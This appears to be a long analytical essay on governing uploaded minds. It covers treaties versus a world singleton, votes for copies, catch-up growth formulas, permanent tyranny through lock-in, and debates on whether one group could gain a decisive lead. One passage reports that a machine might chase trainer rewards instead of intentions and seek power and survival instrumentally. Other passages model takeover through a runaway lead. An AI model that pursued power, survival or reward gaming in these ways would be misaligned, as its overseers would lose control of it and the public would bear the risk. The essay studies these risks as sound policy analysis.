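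Bostrom writes that making such a world safe in general would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". He treats this as one consideration in judging moves towards mass surveillance or a unipolar world, and does not conclude that either is desirable. Preventive policing matters most if one person could build a weapon of mass destruction at home. Stronger global governance matters most if states have a reason to strike first, or if a profitable activity does serious damage that no single country has a reason to prevent.

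Unrestricted copying resembles the profitable activity, but it might not count as devastation under Bostrom's definition. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post that outlines his categories, quotes a threshold of at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. An economy of unconscious modules could produce far more than today's without coming close to this threshold. His earlier worry about the loss of valued traits is therefore a separate reason for global governance, and it would remain even if technology never made mass destruction easy.

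Policing of copying could also be less perfect than policing of homemade bombs. One hidden bomb could kill a great many people, but a hidden computer room would endanger others mainly if it grew, so police could tolerate some small violations if they found the large ones in time. However, even a small operation could do serious harm before it noticeably affected wages if its uploads were designing weapons, or if they were slaves whose suffering mattered in itself.

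### What an agreement would have to do

An agreement on uploads would need at least five functions, and they do not all require the same degree of central power:

| Function | Least that could work | When it would take more |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies | National law | If one country's quota depended on another's count |
| Limiting or taxing copies | National law to protect public budgets, a treaty to hold up wages | If a major power refused to join |
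| Inspecting hardware | A treaty | If efficient machines became small and easy to build |
| Protecting property | National law | If the property were abroad or in space |
| Stopping outsiders | A treaty, if the outsiders are weak | If a strong outsider could defend itself and kept growing faster |

A country could count its copies by requiring every computing centre to register the uploads it ran, much as hospitals report births. That register would be enough to decide who could vote or claim benefits. If countries agreed on quotas for copies, each government would have a reason to report too few, so the others would want to check its count.

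How much coordination a limit on copying needs depends on its purpose. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that anyone who wants to create new minds might have to post a bond large enough to meet the minds' needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. One country could use bonds to protect its welfare system even if its neighbours copied freely. But limiting copying at home would not keep its uploads' wages up if its firms could buy cheaper work from abroad. Bostrom's subsidies for valued traits would face the same problem.

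The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for hardware inspection. It helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. A similar body could offer the best chips to countries that admitted its inspectors. The offer would persuade countries only while a few factories made those chips. Once many countries could build good enough machines themselves, inspectors would need some right to enter buildings uninvited.

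Courts can protect most property within a country. States have sometimes settled disputes over property abroad without a higher authority. In Hear This Idea, Assadi recalls that after the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran formed a joint commission to settle claims against each other out of frozen Iranian assets, and that it dealt with over 90 per cent of the claims. Iran's money was already in American banks, so payment did not depend on goodwill. Nobody holds a comparable deposit for claims to distant stars, so a treaty on those claims would need ships to enforce it or some way to control who could launch.

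Stopping outsiders is the hardest function to perform. Members could sanction a weak country that allowed unlimited copying, but using force against one with nuclear weapons would be very dangerous. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make attacking it far too dangerous. A similar country with a fast-growing population of uploads would be very hard for members to defeat or ignore.

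A plan for world government has no obvious advantage over a plan for a universal treaty in dealing with an armed country that already refuses to join. The authority would face the same missiles as the treaty members, and it would not be a world authority until that country joined or surrendered. It could prevent new outsiders from appearing, but only once everyone was under its control.

### How fast outsiders could catch up

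How much time members would have depends mainly on the difference in growth rates. Let *s* be the share of world output outside the agreement at the start, and let output outside and inside grow continuously at rates *g*_out and *g*_in. The ratio of outside to inside output starts at *s*/(1 − *s*) and grows at the difference between the two rates. Outsiders therefore draw level after

*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g*_out − *g*_in).

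The table compares growth rates like today's with those of a possible upload economy:

| Share outside at the start | Outside grows 3% a year, inside 2% | Outside doubles every month, inside every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 years | 6.3 months |
| 1% | 460 years | 13.3 months |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 19.9 months |
| 0.01% | 920 years | 26.6 months |

At ordinary growth rates, countries can keep policies that make them a little less productive. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might help their economies. Competition has not forced them to change these rules, and at these growth rates it might take centuries to do so. The rules' survival is therefore poor evidence that restrictions on copying minds would last in an economy that doubled every month or two.

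Slowing the outsiders' growth would help much more than getting more countries to join. In the fast case, reducing the outsiders' share tenfold gains less than seven months before they draw level. If sanctions lengthened their doubling time from one month to a month and a half, outsiders who began with 1 per cent would need 40 months to draw level instead of 13. With a doubling time of two months, they would never draw level.

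The formula assumes that nobody changes sides. If outsiders have 1 per cent of world output and a country with another 9 per cent leaves the agreement, the time remaining falls from 13.3 months to 6.3, and the next country has a stronger reason to leave. An agreement with few outsiders could therefore collapse much sooner than the table implies.

The formula also leaves out trade, which could slow or speed the outsiders' growth. Outsiders who had to buy chips from members could not grow freely. But each member would gain by buying cheap outside labour while the others kept up the boycott, and those purchases would finance more copying. Outsiders confined to a small territory might also run short of energy or factory space while they still had only a few per cent of world output, and then the fast rates in the table would no longer apply to them.

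Equal output would not mean equal power. A large alliance with good defences might be safe beside an outsider of the same size, while an outsider with 1 per cent of world output and a new weapon could be dangerous immediately. The crossing time is a rough measure of how long members could delay before restraint became a serious handicap, not a prediction of when they would lose a war.

Members who tolerated small violations would still have to act quickly. Outsiders growing at the fast rate would go from 1 to 5 per cent of world output in less than five months. That is very little time for a conference of human diplomats, but it could be plenty for uploads. For uploads running at 260 times human speed, the rate of Hanson's tiny upload, five months would be equivalent to more than a century at human speed. An agreement would therefore be much stronger if its members trusted uploads to enforce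 it.

### Votes and claims of copied minds

Even a country without foreign rivals would have to decide what to do about voters who could copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, elections would go to whoever could pay for the most copies. If it cost $1 a year to run an upload, a round figure from Hanson's debate with Hughes, 100 million extra voters would cost $100 million a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect countries to amend their constitutions to prevent contests between "voting-clones". They suggest, among other options, that anyone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with the copies.

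A stricter version, "one upload, one vote," would trace every vote to a biological original. An upload from a destructive scan would inherit the person's vote, and if the upload later copied itself, the copies would split that vote. A person who survived the scan would share the vote with the upload. Nobody could gain votes by copying, so a million copies of one person could not vote to confiscate everyone else's property.

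The rule looks much less fair once copies have lived apart for long. Two copies who have spent twenty years in different trades may have little in common, but they would still share one vote. If nearly all uploads belonged to Hanson's 1,000 or so clans, each copied from one original, trillions of uploads would have about 1,000 votes in a world with billions of human voters. The uploads would do nearly all the work, perhaps including the policing, and would have almost no lawful way to change how humans treated them.

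Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans in the same position. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Most societies would probably then restrict reproduction, so it may also be acceptable to restrict copying by uploads that can reproduce as easily. The test gives less support to permanently tiny votes, because few people would say that an adult with a thousand siblings should have a thousandth of a vote.

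An intermediate rule could limit how many new voters each family added in a year and give every permitted copy a full vote. This would treat existing copies as equals, but it would need the same inspections as any other limit, because a family could hide copies until it needed them. Hughes's legislature with separate chambers for personalities and bodies is another possible compromise. National law could set either rule. An international assembly that allocated seats by population, however, would give every member state a new reason to make copies, so it would need a common rule for counting population.

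Votes would also not settle who received public money. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million humans a basic income of $10,000, or $100 billion in total, and then admits a million uploads on equal terms. If the uploads double every month, they will number about 1 billion after ten months, and an equal share of the same fund will be about $97. A human could not survive on this, though an upload with running costs of $1 a year could live very well.

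Dividing the money by need could be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving scarce energy to the digital minds. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. An upload might qualify just because it needs few resources to run, and minds designed for intense pleasure might qualify by a much larger margin. A government that only maximised welfare would then have a reason to let humans die out.

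Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise between humans and digital minds could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing. Humans could still be much richer than today, because digital minds would have made the economy so much larger. Such a bargain would be hard to keep once one side is far stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it and would design later generations to want the same.

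It may be wrong to build minds that consent to an arrangement chosen for them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an artificial mind some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. This reply is weaker for uploads, which inherit the preferences of the people scanned. Altering those preferences to make an upload content with a small vote would be much closer to tampering with a person. Scanning only people who would already accept a small vote would avoid this, but current voters would still be choosing the future electorate.

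### When an agreement becomes a singleton

Assadi puts world government and strong coordination at separate stages but grants the boundary between them may be unclear. He is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and a worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both world government and coordination, if they are strong enough.

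The blog post *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (Technically Exists, 2018) describes how agencies can combine into a higher-level agency, as cells do in an animal. In a singleton, every agency belongs to one at the top. By this standard, an organisation that included every state might count, while a world market would be too loose. But the standard seems too easy to meet unless the organisation can also make its members obey, since every state could join a body that only published statistics.

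Suppose every state signs an agreement to limit copying. If any state can withdraw after a year's notice, the agreement is not a singleton, however well it works in the meantime. If withdrawal is illegal but a few large members could defeat the rest, the agreement still fails Bostrom's condition that a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy. If the other members could reliably defeat any group that tried to leave, and could use the same force to settle taxes and territory, the agreement would be a singleton even without a president or a capital city.

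Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a singleton. Someone who rejects a singleton but wants a permanent, universal agreement that no state could break may be asking for a singleton without calling it one. On Bostrom's definition, the strongest form of Assadi's second stage is a singleton, just as a world government is. Strong defence would not create a singleton, because it would leave many powers that could not overrule each other.

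People still disagree about whether a weaker agreement would suffice. A treaty that members could leave might control copying for a few decades, which could be enough if uploads used the time to design something better. It would not meet Bostrom's long-run requirement, but members could leave if the inspectors became oppressive. They would have to weigh that freedom against the risk that a member would leave to start a race.

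The parties to a treaty would also have a reason to agree early. According to Technically Exists, agents that care only about reproducing themselves are bad at forming higher-level agencies, because each would rather enjoy the benefits without contributing. If unrestricted copying had already filled the world with such agents, a treaty might be as hard to negotiate as a world government.

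## The case against concentrating power first

Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about selection among copies and still think that a singleton formed before uploading is the greater danger. Nobody can leave a singleton the way a state can leave a treaty whose inspectors have become oppressive. A bad world government would also be much harder to remove than a bad national one, and uploading might then make removing it impossible.

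### The checks that would disappear

Bostrom makes part of this case himself. Any government can turn bad, but when one state among many does, the others limit the damage. Bostrom notes that they may invade it, overtake it economically, take in its emigrants, pass on their technology or serve as a model for reformers. A bad singleton would have no other states outside it to do any of this.

Suppose the world has a hundred countries of equal population, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity will live under tyranny. A singleton with the same 10 per cent chance gives the same average, but makes it far more likely that everyone will live under tyranny. The chance of that is one in ten with a singleton, and one in 10^100 with a hundred countries whose fates are independent. Real countries' fates are not independent, since revolutions and bad ideas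 spread, but every wave of tyranny so far has left some countries free.

Outside intervention has ended some terrible regimes. In 1979 Tanzanian troops overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, and Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. By then Amin had ruled for eight years, and the Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of well over a million people.

Removing such checks would not be enough to make a tyranny permanent, because it could still collapse from within. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling to outside pressure and another 2 per cent chance of collapsing from within. It then has an even chance of lasting about 17 years, or about 34 without the outside pressure.

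### Why past tyrannies were short

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considers whether a totalitarian government could rule the whole world and stay in power. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In highlights from a draft on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died, and that Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies in less than thirteen years. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

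Caplan thinks that whether a totalitarian state lasts depends on succession. A new leader may not share the founder's beliefs, especially if he has seen that people live better elsewhere. A totalitarian state could shield its future leaders from foreign influence, but it would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shield them without that risk. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

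Uploading would solve the problem of succession, because an uploaded leader need never die of old age. This is why the order of events matters. If uploading came first, an ageless dictator would still have to deal with foreign armies and free neighbours, but if it came after a singleton had formed, a government that already had no rivals could also do without successors.

North Korea is a partial counterexample to Caplan. Its rulers have twice passed power from father to son despite having a much richer neighbour, and the current leader reportedly went to school in Switzerland without losing his commitment to the system. But the country has fallen far behind, as Caplan's argument predicts.

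On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and the estimate also allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. If the chance of one forming in that time were 20 per cent, his figure would imply that a world government had a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. Anyone deciding whether to create a world government needs this second, much higher probability.

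Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of other disasters could persuade people to unite under one government, when "unification itself is the greater threat". *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly warns that institutions that monitor dangerous technologies would centralise power, and that totalitarians might capture them. It considers such outcomes not particularly likely, partly because citizens and the rest of the world would resist. This is less reassuring for a singleton, which would have no outside world to resist it.

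Caplan also argues that people underrate inaction. He says many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved. The comparison doesn't transfer easily to uploading, because a country can usually replace a failed economic policy, but waiting too long to restrain copying might be irreversible.

### How a regime could last indefinitely

Suppose each change of leader has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a reformer, and leaders last 20 years on average. Over a thousand years there are 50 successions, and the chance that none of them produces a reformer is only about 0.5 per cent. A regime with an ageless leader would have no successions through which a reformer could take power.

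In their paper on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution might preserve its aims for millions of years or longer. They write mainly about artificial general intelligence (machines that can do the mental work humans do), but uploads could fill many of the same roles. The institution's founders would first record their aims. Because a written constitution can be reinterpreted after its authors die, the founders might also leave saved copies of themselves for later officials to consult.

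The institution would then have to protect the record, which digital storage makes fairly easy. Suppose officials keep ten copies in separate places, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year. If officials replace lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in one year is one in 10^20. Even over a billion years, the risk is about one in a hundred billion. The officials are a greater threat, since anyone with authority over all ten sites could alter every copy at once.

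The government would therefore need officials whose aims did not change. It could staff its offices with regularly reset copies, like Shulman's police. If it also spread its hardware widely enough to survive disasters and kept a monopoly of force, accidents or rebels would be unlikely to remove it.

However, an uploaded ruler is harder to preserve than the file that stores him. If he runs continuously, he will learn things and may change his mind, as Deng Xiaoping did after decades in Mao's party. If officials keep restoring him from an old saved state, he will know nothing of recent events and will depend on whoever briefs him. After a thousand years, the people who wrote the briefings would have much of the real power. Several copies of the ruler could check the briefings independently, but they might quarrel over which of them was in charge.

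Some people doubt that any social order could be permanent for a species that reproduces biologically, because its members might evolve better resistance to oppression over tens of thousands of generations. But a government with enough control could counter this by deciding who had children, and uploads would not evolve unless somebody copied or altered them selectively. For several hundred million years, multicellular animals have similarly suppressed cells that grow out of control. Cancer shows that this suppression is imperfect, but an occasional local failure might not matter to a regime.

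The argument is still speculative. In the blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case for this century's importance. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about an institution that lasts a million years.

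The techniques that could make a tyranny permanent could also preserve a liberal constitution, along with its mistakes. If the most enlightened governments of 1750 had been able to make their values permanent, most would probably have preserved the acceptance of slavery.

### The cost of getting there

Even a good singleton might not be worth a terrible war. Bostrom warns that creating one by force would be especially risky if opponents still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also be harmful.

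Hanson argued in *Total Tech Wars* that merely expecting a struggle for supremacy could bring it about. The 2008 post was part of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence. Hanson granted that uploading would be extremely disruptive, and that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the final breakthrough when computers were already cheap. If that group believed it was in a total war, it would share nothing and turn its lead into military power. Others who expected this would have to do the same.

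But Hanson saw no more reason to expect war over uploading than over other large inventions. Most people who gain from a new technology spend their gains peacefully, within a system of property, and he hoped that upload companies would simply seek profits and come to depend on one another. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate the advantages of being first.

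Yudkowsky replied in *Singletons Rule OK* that a world without a singleton could be dreadful even if nobody fought a total war to create one. Agents that can all attack each other must devote much of their resources to defence and deterrence. Without central property rights, they will also race wastefully for space, as Hanson modelled. Yudkowsky pointed out that a future can abolish slavery only if something stops people from keeping slaves on their own computers. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to adopt a common constitution limiting what anyone could do with a computer.

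Yudkowsky's fallback would come after uploading, since uploads would write the constitution, so it does not support creating a singleton beforehand. Hanson did not deny that the right kind of singleton might be desirable. His main concern was what people might do to create one, and Yudkowsky's account of its benefits does not address that concern.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, examine a similar race between the United States and China, though to build artificial intelligence far more capable than humans rather than to upload minds. They argue that a country that joins could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they could win a war. They also think one side might attack to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage,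 but they see reasons to doubt this because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They do not think China is clearly racing yet, but they fear that American talk of a race could make it start, which is close to Hanson's warning.

A race to produce the first upload could also end in defeat or war. Losing control of the upload seems less likely at first, since it would begin with a human's values, but a hurried team might skip the careful selection and testing that Shulman recommends.

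One argument for racing is that the leader could use part of its lead to make the technology safe and then negotiate with its rivals from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the rivals might strike first and that the leader might not give safety much priority. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. This is a serious problem for any plan in which a well-meaning national project becomes a singleton, because defeating foreign tyrants would not stop a dictator from taking over at home.

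But one of their own points supports central control. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and note that the least cautious group may determine the outcome for everyone. If each programme had a 1 per cent chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 52 per cent. A world authority could reduce the number of groups making this decision, but trying to create one by winning a race would probably make every group less careful.

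The two dangers can be compared roughly. Let *r* be the chance that an attempt to form a singleton ends in catastrophe, *q* the chance that a successful attempt leads to permanent tyranny, and *e* the chance that competition among uploads ruins the future if people rely on the best available treaty instead. If the three outcomes are equally bad, the attempt is worthwhile only when

*r* + (1 − *r*)*q* < *e*.

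With *e* at 10 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, *r* must be below about 5.3 per cent for the attempt to be worthwhile. If *q* is 25 per cent instead, even a perfectly safe attempt would be a mistake. Someone who puts *e* at 50 per cent could accept a *q* of 25 per cent and an *r* of up to one third. Forming a singleton by consent would greatly reduce *r* but not necessarily *q*, since later rulers could still turn a voluntary union into a tyranny.

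### Whether power would corrupt a designed mind

Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "absolute power corrupts absolutely". Defenders of a machine singleton answer that his claim is about humans. People who seized power for themselves and their families may have left more descendants, so evolution may have given humans a tendency to abuse power. A machine with a different origin might not share that tendency.

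This is a fair answer to Acton, but a powerful mind could go wrong in other ways. Rendall and colleagues describe the danger that a machine learns to pursue what its trainers reward instead of what they want. They also note that power and survival help with almost any goal, so a machine might seek both without enjoying either. A machine that obeyed its makers perfectly would also be dangerous if they were tyrants. Dictators have always had to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but such a machine would never refuse.

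The answer does not help if the rulers are uploaded humans, who would inherit their originals' weaknesses. Engineers might try to remove the weakness for power, but they may not understand the brain well enough. They could instead scan people with a record of giving up power, though such people rarely seek to rule the world, and none would have held power on this scale. Ordinary humans would run a singleton formed before uploads or human-level machines existed, so Acton's warning would fully apply to it.

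### Whether a singleton would dissolve itself

Another defence is that forming a singleton is easier to reverse than going without one. A singleton that proves to be a mistake can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall self-copying colonists who have already left for the stars. This seems a good reason for people who are unsure what is right to begin with a singleton.

The right to dissolve a singleton is valuable only if the people who hold it would use it when necessary. The rulers of a tyranny would be the least likely to use it. Benevolent rulers might also hesitate, because dissolution would bring back the competition that had justified the singleton.

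Rulers have sometimes given up power. Augusto Pinochet left the presidency of Chile in 1990 after losing a plebiscite, but he stayed on as head of the army, which gave him some protection. South Africa's white government negotiated an end to its rule partly because of foreign sanctions. The rulers of a singleton would face no sanctions, and they would have no foreign country to flee to if their successors broke a promise to keep them safe.

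A founding treaty could make the authority expire after thirty years unless its members renewed it. But someone would have to enforce the expiry against rulers who wanted to stay. If the members kept enough military force to do that, they would have a strong treaty rather than a singleton. The need for a reliable expiry date is therefore a good reason to prefer a strong treaty.

Copying is also easier to reverse on Earth than in space. Uploads on Earth would need power stations and chip factories, which a later authority could find and close, though perhaps only after a fight. The difficulty of recalling colonists is a strong reason to control launches to other stars, but a much weaker reason to create a world government before the first upload.

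### Who would be uploaded first

The first people uploaded might gain great power even if no government intended it. They could think faster than everyone else and copy themselves into a workforce with the same aims. Whether this led to tyranny would depend partly on whether they shared their advantage.

The first uploads could afford to be generous with wealth. If uploads made the economy a thousand times larger, the first ones could give everyone else ten times today's total income and keep 99 per cent. Giving away power would be harder. A group that let others upload would have to trust them not to find a way to run faster or make more copies of themselves. The group could instead make everyone rich while keeping the ability to take the money back. Everyone else would then be comfortable, but no safer if the group changed its mind.

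A promise made before the scan might not help. The upload would remember it, but nobody could enforce it once the upload was strong enough to ignore a court. The first upload would also start out with very little independence, since whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or delete it. At that stage the owners would have the power, and the upload's good character would not protect anyone from them. Anyone choosing whom to scan therefore also has to choose carefully who controls the hardware and when that control passes to the upload.

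The organisers could scan a hundred people from different countries on the same day and give them equal hardware, so that none would start with a lead. Each would have some ability to watch the others. This might work well if they stayed divided enough to check each other, but they could form a ruling class if they had more in common with one another than with the people who chose them.

### Copies on private servers

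The owner of a private computer could hold stolen or illegal copies of a mind and do anything to them, including torture. This gives supporters of a singleton a moral argument that does not depend on competition. If an upload's suffering matters, a world that cannot stop private torture is badly governed, however free it is in other ways.

A world of separate powers could stop some abuse. If a hundred neighbours knew of one owner's abuse, they could jointly threaten to destroy his computers. Punishing him would use up some of each neighbour's resources, and competition might favour those who didn't take part, but the punishers could make up their losses by seizing his property.

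The abuse would be much harder to detect. Inspectors could compare how much power each owner's computers used with what the owner said they were doing, which might expose a very large operation but would probably miss a small one. At the 16 watts Hanson gives for his miniature upload, a hundred captives would need about as much power as a portable electric heater.

A singleton would not automatically protect uploads any better. It would still have to inspect nearly every computer to find the captives, and a tyrant could use the same inspections to find nearly every dissident. The singleton might also be the worst offender. 80,000 Hours warns that an oppressive state could deny rights to morally important artificial minds and exploit them for national goals. Such a state could treat uploads the same way. A private captor might hold a hundred copies, while a world government could hold billions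 on servers that nobody else had the authority to search.

### Safeguards

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, so that they could learn from each other's failures. This would restore some of the benefit of foreign examples, and of emigration if people could move freely between regions. But it would work only if the central authority left the regions alone even when one of them embarrassed it, and a singleton that had already gone bad would have good reason to close such a region down.

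Yudkowsky's constitution for uploads would make power harder to abuse if changing the most basic controls required a large majority. It would work only if voters could not copy themselves to gain extra votes and someone trustworthy counted the votes. The uploads would also need to be equal enough in power when they wrote it, because otherwise whoever controlled the hardware could dictate the terms.

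Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals to concentrate research in an international monopoly, which several writers have modelled on the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. For uploading, such a body would keep any one country from getting far ahead. But governments would have to accept intrusive inspections, and better methods might eventually let people work on ordinary hardware outside the monopoly's control. To stop them, the monopoly would need more and more police powers, and would eventually become very like the singleton it was meant to prevent.

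Countries could share some safety research without any central body. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They recommend sharing AI safety research too, since no country gains if its rival loses control. Researchers could publish ways to detect tampering with an upload or to encrypt a saved mind so that a thief could not run it. They would have to be more careful about publishing ways to test and guarantee an upload's loyalty, because a dictator could use those to staff a permanent regime.

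## Whether one group would gain a decisive lead

A singleton could also form without a treaty or any plan for world government. If one country or company got far enough ahead in uploading or artificial intelligence, it might be able to overrule everyone else before they caught up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technology and other advantages to dominate the world. He is mainly concerned with machines much more intelligent than any human, but the group that made the first cheap uploads might gain such a lead too.

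### When a lead grows

Suppose two groups improve at the same rate, but one is some months behind. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's:

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

These ratios stay the same as long as both groups keep doubling at the same rate. The leader pulls further ahead only if its progress makes its next steps faster and its rivals can neither copy nor buy what it has learned. Suppose a group's first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 23¼ months the leader has doubled five times, while a rival that started six months later has not finished its second doubling. In this example the leader would become infinitely capable after 24 months, so something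 would have to slow it down before then, possibly before its lead became decisive.

Once AI systems do most AI research, the gap between the leader and the rest could grow or shrink. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think the gap can only grow. But if each doubling of AI capability is harder than the last, the laggard may catch up, and it can also save work by copying the leader. The lead also has to be large in absolute terms to matter much. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its power.

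### Hanson's crowded race

In posts from November 2008, Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about whether one group developing uploads would gain a decisive lead. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson thought that the exclusive right to make uploads for less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even if it were worth only $1 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of winning it would be worth $10 billion on average. Once a project with that chance cost less than $1 billion, he expected dozens of groups to try. He expected most to fail within a decade and the others to learn from their mistakes.

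Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the winner's closest competitors to use similar methods and be at most about a year behind. The winner would still have to make its uploads cheaper, get regulatory approval and persuade customers to accept them. A different group might sell the first uploads, and another might be the first to make them very cheaply. He thought the leader's country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more unless there was already a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

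Hanson argued that large leads generally arise when information fails to spread. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. Early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. This is a good reason to expect uploading to spread, but a year is a long time in the economy Hanson predicts. If output doubled every month, a group a year ahead would be about 4,000 times as productive. His forecast is reassuring only if most of the year passes while uploads are still slow and expensive.

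### Shulman's copied engineers

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes what happens when that slow period ends. Once an upload can do an engineer's work for less than an engineer's wage, the project can copy its own engineers instead of hiring more. The copies already know the project, and they can run fast to learn anything else they need. The supply of computers then limits research, rather than the number of skilled people.

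He gives a simple model of this. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work on the design of uploads. Let *h* be the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

*ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

More knowledge (*s*) makes uploads more efficient (*e*), so the same hardware runs more researchers, who add knowledge faster. How fast knowledge grows depends on how quickly *e* rises with *s*, which Shulman leaves open. If *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals a tenth as long. If *e* rises faster than *s*, each doubling takes less time than the last.

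If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, knowledge grows roughly with the square of the time spent, so a lead gradually stops mattering. After one year of work, a group with a six-month lead has four times as much knowledge as its rival, but after ten years it has only 11 per cent more.

Shulman expected rapid gains because a few thousand human researchers would still have been making good progress when uploads first became cheaper than people, so millions of copies of the best researchers should make much more. But those copies might duplicate each other's work, and Hanson expected the easy savings to run out quickly. No uploads exist, so nobody has measured how *e* depends on *s* for them.

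The project would also need a lot of hardware. Shulman thought a government could requisition its country's server farms and would probably take over any private project it knew about. A firm that stayed hidden could have its uploads write music, books and computer games for sale online, without telling customers who made them. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with computers to spare.

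Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. Suppose a copied engineer costs 10 a day to run and could earn 100 a day working for someone else. If the firm keeps the copy for its own research, it pays 10 and gives up a profit of 90, so the research costs it 100 a day, the same price at which a rival could hire the engineer. James Miller, another contributor to the debate, added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow the money to catch up.

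This answer works if the leader is willing to rent out its uploads. Shulman thought it might not be, because selling the technology would probably mean losing sole control of it. A leader that kept its uploads to itself would lose 90 a day on each, but it would have workers that no rival could hire. A firm answerable to its shareholders would find this loss hard to justify for long, though a government that believed it was in a race might consider it worth the money.

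### Yudkowsky's one-day lead

In *Total Nano Domination*, also reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked why no country had used computers to take over the world, even though engineers use computers to design better ones. He attributed this to computer makers' dependence on one another. In another post, he gave the example of a group that makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses. If the group becomes 50 per cent more productive, the total progress it uses rises by half of 1 per cent.

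A group that could make everything itself would keep much more of the benefit. Yudkowsky imagined a world with advanced nanotechnology, in which small factories can build almost anything from nearby materials, including very fast computers. A day before anyone else, one team produces uploads sane enough to do research. They run 10,000 times as fast as a human, so an hour gives them more than a year to work on their own software. If they reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them over 11 years, and they may then reach a million times human speed.

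The leading team could publish its methods so that everyone else could keep up, but it would have to trust every partner not to conceal a way of running uploads even faster. Uploads would already run so fast that fifty minutes would give them nearly a year of thinking time, so even a small undisclosed improvement could matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought somebody would use such powerful computers to build a dangerous artificial intelligence first. He also accepted that a gradual approach would remove the danger he described. If the first good uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give no special advantage.

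Hanson answered with parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought futurists habitually underestimate how much people depend on trade, and he expected future factories to keep buying parts from specialists elsewhere. Making advanced chips today, for example, takes equipment and materials from several countries. Fast uploads would also have to wait for anything that did not speed up with them. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for machines and experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could speed it up at most tenfold.

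### How large the lead would have to be

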